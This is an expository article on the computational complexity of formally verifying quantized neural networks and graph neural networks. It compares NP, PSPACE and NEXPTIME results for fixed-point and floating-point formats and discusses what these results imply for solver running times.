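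A formula with 100 "for every" variables has 2^100 cases, so the network's numbers need 2^100 bits. Such a number is too long to write out, but its width, 2^100, takes only 101 binary digits to write. To generate the patterns the proof needs, the network shifts a number made entirely of ones, subtracts to get a block of zeros followed by ones, and doubles the number of copies of that block in each successive layer. It also repeats the bits chosen for b, so that b can depend only on the variables before it. A bit-vector formula on the outputs then checks all the cases at once.

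The proof therefore needs the bit width to be part of the problem and written in binary. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, pointed this out and presumed that the problem would otherwise be in NP, which the 2026 preprint confirms. A binary width is natural when a supplier delivers a network with exact fractional weights and names the format in which to run it. The preprint treats this situation separately:

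| Network | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | Not covered |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed point, width given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, precision given in binary, exponent width constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, all widths given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

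The proof behind the linear entries in the last three rows is brief and seems incomplete. It relies on linear programs over exact numbers having short solutions, but exact and fixed-point arithmetic can give different answers. For example, 3x = 1 has the solution 1/3 over the reals but none in fixed point at any width, as long as nothing overflows. The entries for already quantized networks don't depend on this step.

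### Checking numbers one bit at a time

To show that the fixed-point problem is in PSPACE, Alsmann and colleagues have to check numbers that are too long to store. They do this with a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only its current state.

Suppose a neuron computes y = 3x. The automaton reads x and y together, starting from the lowest bit, and remembers only the carry. For x = 5, which is 0101 in binary, it works as follows:

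| Bit of x | 3 × bit + carry | Required bit of y | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The required y is 1111, or 15. The carry never exceeds 2, whether x has four bits or a trillion.

For a whole network, the automaton's state contains a carry for every sum, a counter for the current position, and guesses about which ReLUs are active and how each sum rounds. The automaton has to guess which ReLUs are active because the sign bit comes last, but an inactive ReLU must output 0 from the first bit on. It checks these guesses at the end. The bit-vector specification suits this method because a bitwise formula can be evaluated one position at a time. The automaton has exponentially many states, but each takes little memory, so a program can search for a counterexample by guessing the next bits, updating the state and discarding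 the bits it has just used.

The proof assumes that multiplication by any weight works this way. It clearly does for a weight of 3, but 1/3 rounded to a million bits contains about half a million 1s, and each 1 adds another shifted copy of x to the product. The preprint doesn't explain how a small carry could handle so many copies, so its upper bound is more convincing for weights with short binary forms.

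The alignment step in floating-point addition also increases the memory the automaton needs. In the sum 2^24 + 0.75, the exponents are 24 and −1, so the machine shifts 0.75 by 25 places. The automaton has to combine bits that it reads 25 steps apart and store all those in between. With the 8 exponent bits of float32 and bfloat16, the shift between two normal numbers is at most 253 places. With a constant exponent width, the automaton's memory therefore stays small even if the precision grows. If the exponent width can grow too, the shift can become exponentially large, and the bits no longer fit in memory. The only known upper bound is then NEXPTIME, obtained by guessing the entire input and running the network. It is still unknown whether the problem is that hard.

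### Whether the network or the specification is to blame

Earlier research on bit-vector formulas helps to explain which ingredients cause the PSPACE-hardness. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2012), in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width*, showed that writing widths in binary makes the full logic NEXPTIME-complete. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*, then varied the permitted operations:

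| Operations, with widths written in binary | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Bitwise operations and equality | NP-complete |
| The same plus shifts by one place, with or without addition | PSPACE-complete |
| The same plus shifts by any constant | NEXPTIME-complete |

When a formula uses only bitwise operations, each bit position is independent of the others. Two long numbers are unequal if they differ in a single position, so a proof needs to keep only one position for each equality test. If the only constant is 0, a formula of length 50 about million-bit numbers has a solution exactly when the same formula about 50-bit numbers has one. Shifts and carries link neighbouring positions, so this shortcut fails for formulas that use them. A test of whether x + y can differ from y + x for million-bit numbers fits in a few lines, but bit-blasting it produces a huge circuit.

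Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the network, because bit-vector specifications alone are in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language, because linear conditions keep the problem in NP. Both are partly right. The network supplies the shifts and carries, the specification compares all the bits at once, and writing the bit width in binary makes the numbers exponentially long. Removing any one of these appears to bring the problem back to NP, so the extra hardness seems to need all three. The exponentially long numbers are the least realistic of the three, because no chip uses them.

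The two groups also study slightly different networks. In the networks of Henzinger and colleagues, every neuron has its own shift, written in binary. A neuron can therefore copy an input and shift it by any constant, which appears to let the networks express all the formulas in the last row of the table. If so, their version of the problem is not only PSPACE-hard but NEXPTIME-complete, which matches their upper bound.

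The networks in the 2026 preprint have no separate shift operation. Multiplying by a weight could shift a number by 2^100 places only if the weight were a fraction with about 2^100 digits. The preprint's PSPACE upper bound can therefore still hold, but the hardness proof it cites from Henzinger and colleagues doesn't directly apply to its networks. The proof by Fröhlich and colleagues could probably fill this gap, because it needs only shifts by one place, which can be done by multiplying by a weight of 2 or 1/2.

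### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a social network in which accounts are nodes and friendships are edges. In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' values and combines the total with its own value. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a graph neural network that detects bots. An engineer might want to prove that it flags every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute, whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

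Verifying such properties is PSPACE-complete for quantized graph neural networks, even when the conditions are linear and the bit widths are not written in binary. Three bits per number are enough to make the problem this hard. The hardness comes from the unknown graph. With 30 layers, a node's output can depend on nodes up to 30 steps away. If every node has two neighbours further out, the graph around it can contain about two billion nodes, which makes it far larger than the description of the network. A program can still search such graphs in little memory by following one branch at a time.

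If a graph network has a fixed number of layers and each node has only a few neighbours, a counterexample is small enough to write down, and deciding whether one exists is in NP again. A fixed number format helps here because the memory bound relies on there being finitely many values, and rounding is not the cause of the hardness. The bound holds for any reasonable activation function, whereas earlier results for graph networks with ReLU over unlimited numbers were limited.

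### What this says about solver times

The numbers in an 8-bit network have a fixed width, so the PSPACE result doesn't explain why the network is slow to verify. In terms of complexity classes, quantization therefore doesn't make verification harder for the networks that engineers usually deploy, contrary to the popular claim. But two NP-complete problems can need very different amounts of work, because translating one into the other can make it much larger, and the best algorithms for both may take exponential time with different exponents. So the theorems of Alsmann and colleagues don't prove their further conclusion that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead compared to existing real-valued solvers".

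Quantization can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Over the reals, a network without ReLUs can be verified with one linear program. But if quantization restricts each input to 0 or 1, one linear layer can count the true literals in each 3-SAT clause, and the output conditions can require every count to be at least 1. Verifying such networks is therefore NP-hard, even without ReLUs or rounding.

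The same difference affects solvers on larger networks. Once a real-number verifier has decided whether each ReLU is active, only a linear program remains. An 8-bit neuron is a step function with up to 256 steps. Even after the solver has chosen a step for every neuron, the inputs must still be whole numbers, so an integer program remains. The solver can get a linear program by relaxing the steps to a sloping band, but this gives only a bound, like z ≥ −0.25 for the two-weight neuron.

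For a rough comparison, an engineer can use interval analysis to count the cases left for each neuron and multiply the counts. If 20 real-valued ReLUs are undecided, there are at most 2^20 combinations, or about a million. If 20 quantized neurons can each still output five values, there are up to 5^20, or about 10^14. A solver usually rules out most combinations without checking them individually, so neither number can be used to predict its running time. But the comparison shows why narrower intervals help quantized verification so much, and why a larger input region can suddenly make it impractical.

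Complexity classes are even less useful for predicting how hard a particular network is to verify. They describe the worst case as problems grow without limit, and the hardness proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. Verifying a float32 program exactly and verifying a real-number network are both NP-complete, yet bit-precise tools can only handle networks thousands of times smaller than those that real-number tools can. An engineer can estimate how long verification will take for a specific network by timing the solver on a sample of the actual properties, starting with a small input region and enlarging it until the solver times out.
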